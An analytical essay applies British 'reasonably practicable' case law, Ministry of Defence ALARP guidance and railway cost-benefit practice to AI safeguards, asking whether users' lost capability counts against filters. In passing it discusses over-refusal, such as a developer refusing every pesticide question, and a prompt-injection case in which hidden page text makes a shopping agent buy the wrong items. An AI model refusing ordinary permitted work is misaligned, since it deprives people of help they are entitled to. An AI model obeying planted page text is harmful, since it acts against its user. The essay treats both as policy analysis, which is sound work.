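An AI developer is usually closer to the removal firm than to the ambulance service. No one can generally compel it to offer a feature, so it can't claim that it had no choice but to run the risk, as the ambulance service could. The ambulance service also still had obligations to its crews despite its public duty. Hale said that it must not expose them to unacceptable risk, and according to the summary of *Sussex Ambulance NHS Trust v King*, another employee might succeed by showing that the employer had failed to provide suitable equipment. A developer with a useful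 product would also have to look for safeguards that preserve most of its usefulness.

### When a precaution makes the job impossible

Judges applying the words "reasonably practicable" have also considered whether a precaution would defeat the task. In *Coltness Iron Co v Sharp*, a 1938 House of Lords decision, dangerous machinery in a mine was exposed for a few minutes during repairs. An engineer had to watch the gearing on a test run, and a guard would have hidden it. Lord Macmillan said that it was not reasonably practicable to keep the machine fenced during that time. Lord Atkin also noted that the exposure was short and that anyone other than the engineer was unlikely to come near.

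Asquith adopted Atkin's reading of "reasonably practicable" in the same passage of *Edwards* that contains the gross disproportion test. This makes it hard to read "money, time or trouble" as covering only what appears in the accounts. The objection to the guard in *Coltness* was that the engineer could not do the repair with it in place, whatever it cost. The AI equivalent would be a filter that stopped a malware detection product's model from reading malicious code. But the repair was the mine owner's own work, so *Coltness* doesn't establish that losses to customers count.

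A Siberian tiger killed a keeper at Howletts, a zoo in Kent. The Independent reported that a tigress there had killed two other keepers in 1980. The zoo's owner wanted keepers to bond with the animals, but Canterbury City Council banned staff from entering adult tigers' cages. The Independent also reported that an industrial tribunal overturned the ban by a majority.

When the case reached the High Court in 1996, the judges cited *Coltness*. According to the summary of *Langridge, Canterbury City Council v Howletts and Port Lympne Estates*, they held that the 1974 Act is concerned with how people do their work, not with what work they may do. This protects an activity without requiring anyone to show that the public benefits from it. The result also depends heavily on how the work is described. The keepers had to enter the cages if their work was bonding with tigers, but entering was only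 one way to look after them. An AI developer could exploit the same ambiguity by describing every risky function as part of the work itself.

### Two sisters and a ban on lifting

The clearest application of these ideas to the *Edwards* test comes from a dispute about hoists. In *A & Ors v East Sussex County Council & Anor*, Mr Justice Munby (2003) considered the care of two sisters in their twenties with profound physical and learning disabilities. Carers had to move them for almost everything, including getting out of bed and into the bath. Their mother and stepfather wanted the carers to do some of this by hand, but the council wanted them to use equipment to protect their backs. The danger to carers was real, and Munby described a nurse whose back injury from moving patients had left her in lasting pain, incontinent and unable to continue nursing.

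The manual handling regulations applied again. Munby started from Asquith's test, but held that the balance must include the disabled person's needs. The employer had to consider both the likelihood and severity of injury to the carer and how each alternative would affect the disabled person's dignity, wishes, quality of life and access to the community. Munby took from *King* the idea that social utility affects what is reasonable, and expressly extended it to what is practicable.

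Munby rejected the more extreme position on each side. The sisters' barrister argued that carers must lift by hand whenever a hoist would measurably impair the sisters' rights, unless the carer faced a very high risk of very serious injury. The independent handling adviser would have allowed manual lifting only if a hoist could not do the job, or in exceptional circumstances such as a fire or a long power failure. Munby expected the balance to favour hoists for most routine lifts at home. But he thought a blanket ban on manual lifting was very unlikely to be lawful, and that carers would probably act unlawfully if they stopped taking the sisters swimming because the pool had no hoist.

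Under HSE's checklist, a lost swim would not count as a cost. HSE's rule on transferred risk would not clearly cover it either, since the loss is mainly of enjoyment and social life. Under Munby's reasoning, that loss could decide the question. His reasoning also applies naturally to over-refusal. A developer that refuses every question about pesticides resembles a council that forbids every manual lift, because both withhold something from one group to protect another without looking at individual cases.

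The comparison is limited because the council was a public authority with a statutory duty to arrange the sisters' care, and Munby relied heavily on their human rights. He also confined his principles to care workers supporting disabled people in their own homes. A programmer who loses a coding feature has no similar right to it. A blind user who depends on a model to read her post has a more serious interest, but a private developer does not owe her the duties that the council owed the sisters.

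### Reasonable care and reasonable practicability

Outside the care of disabled people, the case for counting social utility in reasonable practicability relies on how similar that standard is to the ordinary duty of care. Lord Mance (2011), in *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others*, considered whether knitting companies should have protected workers from noise that official guidance then treated as acceptable. He said that the criteria for reasonable practicability must "very largely reflect" those for the ordinary duty of care. Both involve weighing the nature and gravity of a risk against the steps that might reduce it. If a patient's need for speed helps to show that an ambulance service took reasonable care, it would be odd for a judge to ignore that need when deciding what was reasonably practicable for the service.

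Mance also discussed *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), a House of Lords decision about a worker killed when a rare geological condition brought down a mine roof. The owner could have propped every roof, but the judges held that the law did not require it. Lord Reid said that a practicable precaution is necessary unless it would be unreasonable "in the whole circumstances". He considered, among other things, that the props would have given miners a false sense of security. That is hardly a cost in money, time or trouble, the sacrifices Asquith had listed in *Edwards* five years earlier. Lord Keith doubted that comparing the risk with the sacrifice in those terms could alone settle an employer's liability.

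Neither case decides whether benefits to the public count. Mance said that the point about reasonable practicability did not strictly arise, and the criteria he named do not include social utility. The case concerned deafness in knitting factories, so he had little reason to consider it. In *Marshall*, the false sense of security was a disadvantage for the miners the props were meant to protect.

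Mance himself acknowledged differences between negligence and the factory legislation in *Baker* that support the opposing view. In negligence, the injured person must prove that the employer failed to take reasonable care. Under the legislation, once a worker had shown that the workplace was unsafe, the employer had to prove that making it safe was not reasonably practicable. A breach of the legislation could also be a crime. These differences don't necessarily change which factors a court weighs, but they do affect who has to supply the evidence, so a developer relying on forgone user benefits would have to prove them.

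Some authority suggests a narrower list of factors. In *Austin Rover* (1990), the House of Lords interpreted the general duties in the 1974 Act. A note on the case in the summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board* gives the relevant factors as the foreseeable risk of injury and the cost of the preventive measures. The list leaves out benefits to others, unless losing them is part of the "cost". Patten (2012) reports in *The correct approach* that the Court of Appeal still had to remind judges that the duties in the manual handling regulations differ from many duties in negligence. It did so again in *Ghaith v Indesit*, a year after *Baker*, when it overturned another trial judge's decision.

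There is also an objection of principle. Parliament imposed these duties to protect people from risk, and almost every dangerous industry is useful to somebody. If public value counted freely, the mine owner in *Edwards* could have argued that Britain needed coal, and workers would receive less protection the more the country depended on them. Munby saw a similar danger in hints that carers accept extra risk by choosing the job, and replied that such arguments would justify sending boys up chimneys.

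This objection is strong against vague claims that an industry is valuable, but weaker against evidence that a particular precaution would hurt specific people. In considering whether to excuse the ambulance service, Hale asked what calling the fire brigade would have meant for a patient who needed to leave his house, rather than relying on the general usefulness of ambulances. By the same approach, an AI developer should get little credit for the general benefits of AI, but might get some for showing that a filter stops farm workers from finding out what to do about a pesticide spill.

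A court could therefore probably count some user losses under the statutory test, and Munby has already done so in one setting. But the risk from AI often falls on strangers, whereas Humphrey, King and the sisters' carers were employees doing the risky work. Their employers could train them, adapt the task and watch for trouble. A developer can do none of this for a person attacked with the model's help, so it is harder to argue that the victim should bear more risk for the users' benefit.

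The cases don't supply a disproportion factor for such losses either. Munby called the interests he had to balance "incommensurables", meaning they have no common unit, and held that neither the carers' rights nor the sisters' rights automatically prevailed. That makes it harder to justify the heavy weighting in favour of safety that HSE applies when the only sacrifice is the duty-holder's money.

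## Loss of military capability as a cost in British defence safety

Judges have had to decide case by case whether "reasonably practicable" covers losses other than money, but the Ministry of Defence had settled the point for British military equipment by 2007. *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), Issue 4 of Defence Standard 00-56, defines ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) so that the cost of reducing a risk includes "the loss of defence capability as well as financial or other resource costs".

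Capability here means roughly what the armed forces can do with their equipment. For example, a speed limit on an armoured vehicle makes it less likely to roll over but slower to escape an ambush. Under the definition, the ministry can count the slower escape as part of the cost of the speed limit. An AI developer might likewise want to count a weaker or more cautious model as part of the cost of a safeguard.

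### How the wording has changed

The Ministry of Defence's *SMP07* (2007), a procedure for the teams that buy and support equipment, repeats the definition and includes "penalties to military capability" in the cost. A less clear passage allows teams to balance costs against the value of preventing a death "and other factors such as delay or reduction in capability". Read literally, this counts lost capability as a benefit, like a saved life, which the ministry is very unlikely to have meant.

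The Ministry of Defence's *ALARP in a Military Equipment Capability Context* (2013), a leaflet for the same teams, describes the sacrifice as "money, time, trouble and capability" in one paragraph but as "money, time and trouble" in another. A third paragraph partly reconciles the two by treating the effects of withdrawing a capability as part of "time and trouble", because withdrawing it may itself endanger people.

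The two versions would have different results for AI. A chemistry student's unanswered question counts as a cost if lost capability is a separate kind of sacrifice, but not if capability counts only because losing it is dangerous. The second version would cover cases more like that of a farm worker who has spilled pesticide on his skin and can't get an answer.

The Ministry of Defence's 2019 training slides, *Journey to ALARP*, repeat the 2007 definition on one slide. Another slide measures the sacrifice in money, time or trouble and counts only what the duty-holder incurs.

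The Ministry of Defence's current texts still differ on whether the definition of ALARP includes loss of military capability. *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2021), the version in force, now defines ALARP in HSE's terms, as weighing a risk against "the trouble, time and money needed to control it", but keeps the line about penalties to military capability further down. *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) 105 Safety Risk Management* (2026), which covers munitions and explosives, still includes the loss of defence capability in its definition. Both attribute their definitions to Defence Standard 00-056, so at least one is probably quoting an issue that the ministry has replaced. The *Management of health and safety in defence master glossary* defines ALARP by gross disproportion and lists no costs.

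Military aviation treats capability differently. Issue 9 of the Ministry of Defence's *RA 1210*, the regulation on who owns risks to life, describes the sacrifice as "time, money or trouble", with no mention of capability. The duty-holder considers the benefit of flying only after a risk is ALARP, weighing the remaining risk against the expected benefit to decide whether it is tolerable. A more urgent operational need can justify a greater risk.

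Suppose that modifying a helicopter's rotor would ground half the fleet for three months. Under a definition like the one in the munitions code, the lost flying counts as part of the modification's cost and could excuse the ministry from making it. Under the aviation rule, lost flying could not excuse the ministry unless somebody argued that it was a form of "trouble". The need to fly could justify only the risk that remained after the ministry had taken every reasonably practicable measure. An AI developer under the aviation rule would have to add any filter whose cost in time, money or trouble was not grossly disproportionate. The benefits to users would then be a factor in whether it could release the filtered model.

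### Restrict the equipment, or stop using it

The 2019 slides include a flowchart for deciding whether an activity may go ahead. The team first assesses the risk and looks for ways to reduce it, through design if possible and otherwise through procedures, restrictions or limitations. It then works through up to three questions:

1. Is the risk tolerable and ALARP now without a capability restriction? If so, the activity goes ahead in full.
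2. If not, is the risk tolerable and ALARP with a restriction? If so, the activity goes ahead in its restricted form.
3. If not, do exceptional circumstances prevail? If so, the activity continues until they end and then stops. Otherwise it does not take place.

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the team also checks whether the risk will need further action to stay ALARP. If so, the team sets the action and a due date.

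If the armoured vehicle tends to roll over on bends, better suspension would reduce the risk without restricting what it can do. If that isn't enough, the team considers the speed limit. A vehicle that is still too dangerous at 30 mph stays in the depot, unless troops need it to get out of a place under attack.

The team can't answer the flowchart's first question without weighing the speed limit, which appears only in the second. The limit is a safeguard that also reduces capability, and by the ministry's definition its cost includes the lost speed. If that cost is grossly disproportionate, a tolerable risk is already ALARP at full speed. Otherwise, the risk is not ALARP until the limit is in place.

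Lost capability is a much weaker argument against a safety measure when the risk is intolerable. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Issue 8, 2023) requires that such risks be reduced "irrespective of cost". If a risk remains intolerable after every other reasonably practicable measure has been taken, Ministry of Defence procedure suggests redesigning the system or changing the capability required of it.

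A senior figure called the Operating Duty Holder is informed or involved "as appropriate" at the first question, must be involved at the second and must lead at the third. In military aviation, according to the Ministry of Defence, Operating Duty Holders own medium and high risks, while very high risks go to a Senior Duty Holder. All these duty holders are personally accountable to the Secretary of State, through their superiors. The equivalent in an AI company would be to move the decision from the product team to a named executive.

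The Ministry of Defence defines exceptional circumstances as cases where not carrying out the activity "presents a greater risk to safety or national security than ceasing the activity". The wording is muddled, since not doing something and ceasing to do it are much the same, but it is clearly meant to compare the danger of stopping with the danger of carrying on. A vehicle that is merely useful would fail this test, as would a popular chatbot, however much its users enjoyed it. An AI system that protects hospital networks from intruders might pass, if switching it off would expose patients to more harm than its own faults do.

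When exceptional circumstances apply, the Ministry of Defence declares the risk "Tolerable and ALARP" for as long as they last, even though the team has answered no to both earlier questions. The ministry is more candid in the text of the 2013 leaflet, which says that commanders may operate "outside the ALARP boundary" for very short periods to meet an immediate operational need.

### Using capability to justify a delay

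The leaflet gives lost capability a narrower role than the 2007 definition does. It mostly allows a team to keep equipment in service while a safeguard is being introduced. The Ministry of Defence says a team may call a risk ALARP and tolerable before every measure is fully in place if this maintains essential capability. It would not permit the same delay if the only reason were money.

In the leaflet's hypothetical example, a military system poses an unacceptable risk, but its operational benefits rule out removing the hazard. An engineering change would make the risk broadly acceptable, but would take considerable time to design, test and install. A weaker interim control could be ready quickly and would make the risk tolerable. The team may adopt the interim control and keep using the system if the Operating Duty Holder agrees to manage the risk, but the team must still make the engineering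 change as soon as reasonably practicable.

The ministry attaches strict conditions to this permission. The team needs a fully costed programme for the permanent fix, and the risk loses its ALARP status if the programme misses its dates, particularly for financial reasons. The operational need must be closely defined, with any excluded uses stated. If that need changes, the team must justify the risk again.

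These conditions would suit some AI safeguards well. Suppose a model can shop on websites, and its developer finds that hidden text on a page can make it buy the wrong things. A proper fix will take six months. The developer could require confirmation before every purchase, which restricts the model's capability but keeps it in service. Under the leaflet's conditions, the developer would also have to fund the fix, set a date for it and, in the meantime, switch off uses that did not need the feature. If it then moved the engineers to a more profitable project and missed the date, it could no longer claim that the risk was ALARP.

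### A price for deaths but not for capability

The 2019 slides also show how the Ministry of Defence applies disproportion factors. In their example, an accident that would kill two people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, and the equipment has 20 years of service left. At £2m a death, preventing the accident is worth 0.001 × £4m, or £4,000 a year, and £80,000 over the 20 years. The disproportion factor depends on the class of risk. The slides give the limits for classes B and D, and the others can be calculated in the same way.

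| Class of risk | Factor | Limit per year | Limit over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (unacceptable) | 10 | £40,000 | £800,000 |
| B (tolerable) | 6 | £24,000 | £480,000 |
| C, upper part (tolerable) | 4 | £16,000 | £320,000 |
| C, lower part (tolerable) | 2 | £8,000 | £160,000 |
| D (broadly acceptable) | 1 | £4,000 | £80,000 |

A factor of 1 removes the requirement that the disproportion be gross, so the test for class D is an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. The limit for class A has little practical use, because the ministry requires unacceptable risks to be reduced anyway.

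The example leaves out lost capability, which could easily exceed these sums. Suppose the equipment is a fleet of armoured vehicles that costs £10m a year to own and run, and the ministry values the fleet at exactly what it spends on it. A speed limit that removes 1% of the fleet's usefulness then costs £100,000 a year, two and a half times the highest annual limit in the table. The speed limit would have to prevent about £17,000 of expected harm a year to be required for a class B risk, more than four times the amount in the example. It might do so, since lower speeds make several kinds of accident less likely, and the slides include a reminder to consider cumulative risk.

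The problem would be larger for a widely used AI model. If a filter costs each of 50 million users 10p a month in lost usefulness, the total is £60m a year. The developer could argue that this outweighs almost any modest estimate of the harm prevented, although no single user would notice the loss.

The slides suggest a way to limit such losses: a "global" solution may be grossly disproportionate when a more local one is reasonably practicable. For example, a speed limit on bends reduces capability much less than a speed limit everywhere. Similarly, an AI developer that could not justify blocking a function for everyone might still have to block it for users whose identity it had not checked. Counting lost capability would then change which safeguard the developer had to adopt, but it would still have to adopt one.

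SMP07 gives a value of about £1m for a death but no value for a lost capability. It allows cost-benefit analysis only where no factors other than cost and risk are relevant. Where other factors matter or are hard to express in money, the Ministry of Defence says teams can use decision analysis, in which they weight each factor, score each option on every factor, and choose the option with the highest weighted total.

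Suppose a team gives the full-speed vehicle 4 for safety, 9 for capability and 8 for cost, and gives the speed-limited vehicle 8, 5 and 7. With weights of 5 for safety, 3 for capability and 2 for cost, the speed-limited vehicle scores 69 against 63 for the full-speed vehicle. If the weight on capability rises to 5, the full-speed vehicle scores higher, by 81 to 79.

This avoids putting a price on capability, but it drops the gross disproportion test. The option with the higher total is chosen even if it leads by a single point, so safety gets extra weight only if the person setting the weights provides it. An AI developer that scored its own safeguards this way could get the answer it wanted by making a small adjustment that outsiders would find hard to challenge.

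### The ministry and the AI developer

The defence definition may be consistent with HSE's rule that only the duty-holder's costs count. The duty-holder in the Ministry of Defence standard of 2007 is "a MOD person", and the armed forces use the equipment themselves. If the vehicle is slower, the ministry's own work suffers. The definition therefore adds a new kind of loss, but only the duty-holder's own. The closest AI equivalent is an organisation that builds a model for its own staff, such as a hospital that develops one to read scans. If a company sells a model to the public, most of the losses it would be counting fall on others.

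In the defence system, an AI developer most resembles the contractor that makes the vehicle. Contractors analyse hazards and supply evidence, but under the 2023 standard the Ministry of Defence allows only its own accountable persons to judge whether a risk is ALARP and tolerable. In a related procedure on safety requirements, the Ministry says that only it can balance a system's military benefits against the risks. The manufacturer therefore can't decide that a faster vehicle is worth more rollovers. By the same logic, somebody other than the developer would decide how much an AI model's capability was worth. A large business customer might decide this for a model used only by its own staff, but for a free public chatbot the obvious candidate is a regulator.

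The Ministry of Defence also has better reasons than a developer to weigh safety against capability, because it loses people if it accepts too much danger and may lose battles if it accepts too little capability. It acts for the public, who pay for the equipment and rely on it for protection. An AI developer earns money from capability, while much of the harm from misuse falls on people who never dealt with the developer. The ministry is still not impartial, since its officers want equipment that works. It forbids teams to justify a risk by the limits of a project's budget, and warns them against changing a safety criterion because it wasn't met. A developer would need at least these restraints if it were allowed to count lost capability as a cost.

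The people at risk differ too. Military personnel train for dangerous work and know that it is part of the job, although they do not choose the vehicle. Under the munitions code, one factor that may affect an ALARP decision is whether people understand a risk and take it on as part of their duty or a third party imposes it on them. In an example severity scale from the Ministry of Defence, a single death is "catastrophic" among people not associated with the activity, but multiple deaths are needed for that rating among those directly involved.

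The Ministry of Defence's aviation regulation similarly treats one death of a member of the public as equal in severity to three or more deaths of employees engaged in the activity. A hazard likely to kill one such employee about once in ten years is a medium risk, but it is a high risk if the victim would be a member of the public. SMP07 goes further and allows three sets of limits on tolerable risk, with the strictest for the public.

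The defence approach therefore fits AI best where the person who benefits from a capability also runs the risk. A programmer who lets a model edit files without asking may lose some of his own work, and he can reasonably prefer that risk to approving every change. The nerve agent filter is different because the chemistry students who are refused answers are not the likely victims of an attack. The ministry's criteria would put those victims in the group with the strictest limits. If the risk to them were intolerable, the students' losses would not excuse the developer from reducing it.

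## Train delays and lost capacity in British railway safety decisions

An AI company is more like a railway than the armed forces, because its safeguards mostly inconvenience its customers. If a railway slows its trains to make a junction safer, its passengers get home later. The railway loses money only if passengers stop buying tickets or it has to compensate them.

### When lateness counts

The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates safety on Britain's railways, followed HSE in counting only the duty-holder's own costs. Its *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA)* (2016) told inspectors to leave out passengers' inconvenience and the cost of travelling another way, unless the duty-holder bore them. Inspectors were to count any compensation a company paid and any fares it lost because its trains ran more slowly. They would therefore ignore the ten minutes a speed limit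 added to a commuter's journey home each evening, but would count the fares lost if she switched to driving.

Extending ORR's worked example shows how much this leaves out. A scheme costs £5m and prevents the equivalent of 0.6 deaths a year for ten years. After adjusting for tax, borrowing and the timing of payments, ORR puts the costs at £6.67m and the benefits at £9.04m, so ORR would expect the company to go ahead. If the scheme also made 40 million passengers a year 30 seconds late, and an hour of their time were worth £10 (these figures are invented), they would lose about £3.3m a year, or £28m over the ten years at ORR's discount rate of 3.5%. Counting their time would raise the costs to nearly four times the benefits.

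It is unclear whether four times is gross, because ORR dropped fixed disproportion factors in 2008 in favour of professional judgement. The rail industry takes a similar approach in *Taking Safe Decisions*, a guide from its Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB). *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* (Jack, 2017) explains that companies compare the cost of a measure with the ordinary value of the deaths it prevents, not a multiple of that value. The industry interprets the word "gross" as acknowledging that estimates of risk are uncertain, particularly for rare disasters. For example, two similar train crashes, at Southall and Ladbroke Grove, killed 7 and 31 people. On this reading, an AI developer would have to accept costs well above the benefits, since the risks from its models are harder to estimate than those of a train crash.

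When ORR consulted on an earlier version of its guidance, Passenger Focus, a group representing passengers, thought it "odd" to count benefits to third parties but not costs, according to ORR's *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA)* (2008). Network Rail, which owns the tracks, wanted duty-holders to be able to consider costs to companies they had contracts with. ORR disagreed with both. It replied to Passenger Focus that the test compares duty-holders' net costs with the safety benefits to society, which mostly restates the rule rather than defending it.

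Passengers' convenience has more influence on decisions companies make for commercial reasons. RISSB's *Safe Decisions* (2016), an Australian adaptation of the British guide, gives performance, reliability and customer service as the reasons for major investments such as new trains and signalling. A company may also go beyond its legal duty if it thinks passengers will like the result. But it can't use customer service to justify doing less than the law requires, except through the fares and compensation it may already count.

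ORR withdrew its cost-benefit guidance in March 2025 so that the industry would have a single source, according to Godfrey and Hines (2025), in *ORR’s review of approaches to assessing the costs and benefits*. RSSB, which now provides the official guidance, updated its own version that July. In *From risk to return*, RSSB said it was working with ORR to avoid gaps, so the guidance probably still includes the rule on passengers' losses.

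### A cheaper way to stop trains at red signals

Automatic Train Protection (ATP) applies the brakes if a driver is about to pass a red signal or is going too fast. The inquiry into the Clapham Junction crash recommended fitting it to the network after pilot schemes, according to Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*. In March 1995 the Transport Secretary, Brian Mawhinney, decided against fitting it nationally.

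Mawhinney told Parliament that, excluding trespassers and suicides, about 3% of railway deaths and injuries came from accidents that ATP would prevent (Hansard, 1995). British Rail and Railtrack, the company that then owned the tracks, had advised him that the costs "far outweigh the benefits". The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, agreed and thought other safety spending would save more lives for the money. A proposed device to remind drivers not to start against a red signal could deliver up to a quarter of ATP's benefits. Mawhinney gave no figure for ATP's cost and did not mention delays or lost capacity.

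He did accept that ATP might be justified on parts of the network, and that new high-speed lines should have it as standard. In *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2022), ORR similarly said that a duty-holder should judge a precaution by the cost of fitting it to one piece of equipment, not to every similar piece. (SFAIRP, "so far as is reasonably practicable", is the statutory phrase behind ALARP.) By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not use the cost of fitting filters to all its models as a reason to reject one for its most dangerous model.

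After the Southall crash in 1997, the government made regulations requiring Automatic Train Protection (ATP) where reasonably practicable. Everywhere else, the regulations required the cheaper Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) by the end of 2003 (Hansard, 2002). TPWS applies the brakes only at selected places. Railtrack planned to fit it at 12,000 critical signals and hazardous speed restrictions, according to Railway Gazette.

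Railtrack estimated that TPWS would prevent about 65% of accidents caused by passing red signals, at about 20% of the cost of ATP. If ATP cost £100m and prevented 100 such accidents, TPWS would cost £20m and prevent 65 of them, at about £300,000 each. The extra £80m for ATP would prevent only 35 more, at about £2.3m each. The industry later estimated that TPWS would remove over 80% of the risk that ATP could prevent. If TPWS prevented 80 of the 100 accidents, each of the remaining 20 would cost £4m to prevent, 16 times as much as each of the first 80.

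The case for a burdensome safeguard is much weaker once a less burdensome one is in place. An AI developer could exploit this by fitting a weak filter first, then rejecting a strong one because little risk remained. Inspectors could prevent this by comparing each filter with no filter, as well as with the other.

According to Jack, a cost-benefit analysis did not show that even TPWS was needed to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, but the government required it anyway, as elected politicians may do in response to public concern. In its own assessment, HSE had valued each death prevented at £2.65m, more than twice the £1.14m that officials used for road safety, according to a written answer in Hansard.

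After two passenger trains collided at Salisbury, Network Rail considered altering existing TPWS equipment. Godfrey and Hines (2026) report in *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* that Network Rail decided the changes were not reasonably practicable and would not reduce the risk investigators had identified from poor grip between wheel and rail.

### A safety system that would have removed trains

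The 1999 crash at Ladbroke Grove, near Paddington, revived the case for full ATP. In March 2001, a joint inquiry by Professor John Uff and Lord Cullen called for regulations requiring full ATP by 2008 on all routes where trains exceed 160 km/h, according to Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*. The new equipment would come from the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), but only its most basic level, Level 1, was ready.

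According to BBC News, the Commission for Integrated Transport, which advised the government, objected that the signalling changes for Level 1 would mean an estimated 15% fewer trains and more than 20 extra deaths a year among passengers who switched to cars. Professor David Begg of the Commission put the extra deaths at "up to 20" and said the railway would be spending £3.5bn to save less than one life. He probably meant one life a year, which fits Railway Gazette's later figure for ERTMS on lines that already had TPWS. On that reading, if the system lasted 40 years, each life saved would cost at least £88m.

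On the Commission's figures, the choice of disproportion factor makes no difference, because a measure that saves one person on the railway but leads to 20 deaths on the roads has no net safety benefit to multiply.

The industry's own ERTMS team reached similar conclusions in April 2002, estimating that installing Level 1 prematurely could cost up to £6bn and would reduce capacity (Hope 2002). Richard Bowker, the chairman of the Strategic Rail Authority, wanted to wait for Level 2 and said that Level 1 would "force people onto our already crowded roads" (METRO Magazine, *rail safety system ‘not good enough’*, 2002).

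The team's analysis therefore included both lost capacity and movement between rail and road. Technical reviewers, in HSE's *Train Protection*, found that predicted shifts between modes of transport strongly influenced the team's conclusions about safety. HSE's economic reviewers agreed that the railway should not install ERTMS to the inquiry's timetable, but they found that the team's economic analysis seriously overstated or understated important effects. In February 2003 the government accepted that the timetable was not viable.

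| | Level 1, fitted early | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £3.5bn | £3.7bn over 40 years |
| Lives saved on the railway | Fewer than 1 a year | 56 over 40 years |
| Effect of people switching between rail and road | About 20 extra deaths a year | 99 fewer deaths over 40 years |
| Cost per life saved on the railway | At least £88m | £66m |

The Level 1 figures are the Commission's, with the 40-year life assumed. Ministers gave the Level 2 figures in two written answers of June 2003, one on the cost (Hansard, 2003) and the other on the lives saved (Hansard). Including people's moves between rail and road weakened the case for Level 1 but strengthened it for Level 2, because the team expected Level 2 to attract people out of their cars. According to the second answer, the 56 and the 99 are not strictly comparable because the team calculated them by different methods. Adding them anyway reduces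 the cost per life to £24m.

Even that is far above any value that British officials put on preventing a death. The team expected ERTMS to bring £7.5bn of benefits over the 40 years. At £1.14m each, 155 lives are worth £177m, about 2% of that sum, so nearly all the benefit must have come from something other than saving lives. Muttram (2002), of the industry body Railway Safety, concluded that a case could be made for Level 2 only after including business effects and movement between rail and road.

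These were decisions about what the government should require, so officials could consider costs beyond those of one company. The Department for Transport's *TAG unit A1.1 cost-benefit analysis* (2025), its guidance on appraising transport schemes, includes all significant costs and benefits to users. A railway company applying the gross disproportion test could count its lost fares but not passengers' loss of train services, though it might deduct the road deaths from the safety benefit as a transferred risk.

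### How many passengers would have to drive?

Evans and Addison (2009), in *Interactions between rail and road safety in Great Britain*, give the accident rates needed to check the Commission's claim. They estimated that a billion average rail journeys involve 82 deaths, including those on trips to and from stations and those of other people, such as pedestrians. The same journeys by car would involve 180. A traveller's risk per kilometre is about ten times higher by car than by train, but the whole journey is only about twice as dangerous by car, mainly because rail passengers run most of their risk while walking to and from the station.

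Britain had about a billion rail journeys a year at the time. If 15% fewer trains meant 150 million fewer rail journeys, and every displaced passenger drove instead, the car journeys would cause 27 deaths. The lost rail journeys would have caused 12, so the net increase would be 15. But Evans and Addison classed 39% of rail journeys as "captive", because the travellers had no car or no driving licence. If only the other 61% of displaced passengers drove, and the rest crowded onto the remaining trains, the net increase would be 9.

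The Commission's figure therefore looks high, unless the lost journeys were much longer than average, as they might be on fast lines. But its conclusion doesn't depend on the figure. Each diverted journey adds about 98 billionths of a death, so 10 million such journeys, or 1% of all rail journeys, would cancel out one life saved on the railway.

Evans and Addison asked what happens when passengers pay for safety through higher fares. They used travel survey data to estimate how many people would switch to cars if fares rose, and then applied their accident rates. They considered two measures. The first reduces all railway risk by 10% and adds 0.5% to fares. The second, which resembles a new train protection system, reduces risk by 10% for passengers only and adds 5% to fares, which sends about 15 million journeys a year onto the roads.

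| Change in deaths per billion rail journeys | Fares rise 0.5% | Fares rise 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reduction on the railway | −3.32 | −1.26 |
| Fewer people on trains | −0.04 | −0.47 |
| Fewer trips to and from stations | −0.07 | −0.71 |
| More car journeys | +0.27 | +2.63 |
| Net change | −3.16 | +0.19 |

The cheaper measure keeps nearly all its benefit, while the expensive one loses all of it. But when Evans and Addison assumed that rail passengers drive more safely than average, the expensive measure produced a net saving of up to 0.44 deaths. They considered the switch to cars a secondary objection anyway. The expensive measure would raise £130m a year to prevent about two deaths, counting serious injuries as fractions of a death, or roughly £60m per death before allowing for its other safety benefits. Few people would think it worth the money even if no one switched to a car.

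AI users can switch too, and more easily than rail passengers, who need a licence to drive instead. Suppose a filter removes 10% of the harm done with a model, but some users leave for an unfiltered rival that is twice as dangerous per user. Total harm rises if more than about 9% of them leave. If the filter removes 90% of the harm, the threshold is nearly half. These thresholds assume that all users are equally likely to leave. People planning an attack are probably more likely to look for an unfiltered model than chemistry students are, which would lower both thresholds.

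A developer would be tempted to overuse this argument, since it could claim that almost any safeguard would send users somewhere worse. The railway calculations suggest asking the developer for evidence of how many users leave, where they go, and how much greater the risk is there. Evans and Addison had a national travel survey and accident records for each mode of transport, but no AI developer has comparable data on people who have stopped using its model.

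### Making someone pay for the delay

On Britain's railway, compensation payments move some losses from one company to another. Network Rail owns the track, while separate companies run most of the trains. Under Schedule 4 of the track access agreements, Network Rail compensates train operators for lost revenue and some of their costs when it closes a line for work. Under Schedule 8, operators receive compensation for revenue lost through lateness and cancellations attributed to Network Rail or to other operators.

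ORR's 2016 guidance allowed Network Rail to count Schedule 4 payments as part of the cost of fitting a safety measure. If the measure later made trains more punctual, Network Rail had to deduct any significant saving in Schedule 8 payments. Without the contracts that require these payments, the lost fares would be another company's loss, and ORR's rule would exclude them.

The payments are based on the operator's lost revenue, not the passengers' lost time. For example, suppose that fitting new equipment closes a line for a day and delays 20,000 passengers by an hour each. At £10 an hour, they lose £200,000. If some travel less and the operator loses £60,000 in fares, Network Rail pays the operator £60,000 and may count that as a cost, but it doesn't count the passengers' £200,000. Passengers with few alternatives, such as those without a car, mostly keep travelling, so they add least to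 the counted cost.

AI companies' contracts could pass on users' losses in the same partial way:

| Arrangement | What reaches the developer's accounts | What stays with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per request | Fees for requests that users stop making | Any value above the fee |
| Monthly subscription | Fees from those who cancel | The losses of those who stay |
| Service contract with refunds for downtime | Refunds when a safeguard takes the model offline | Refusals, because the model is still running |
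| Service contract with a limit on wrongful refusals | Refunds when the model exceeds the limit | Losses below the limit or above the refund |
| Free use | Nothing directly | The whole loss |

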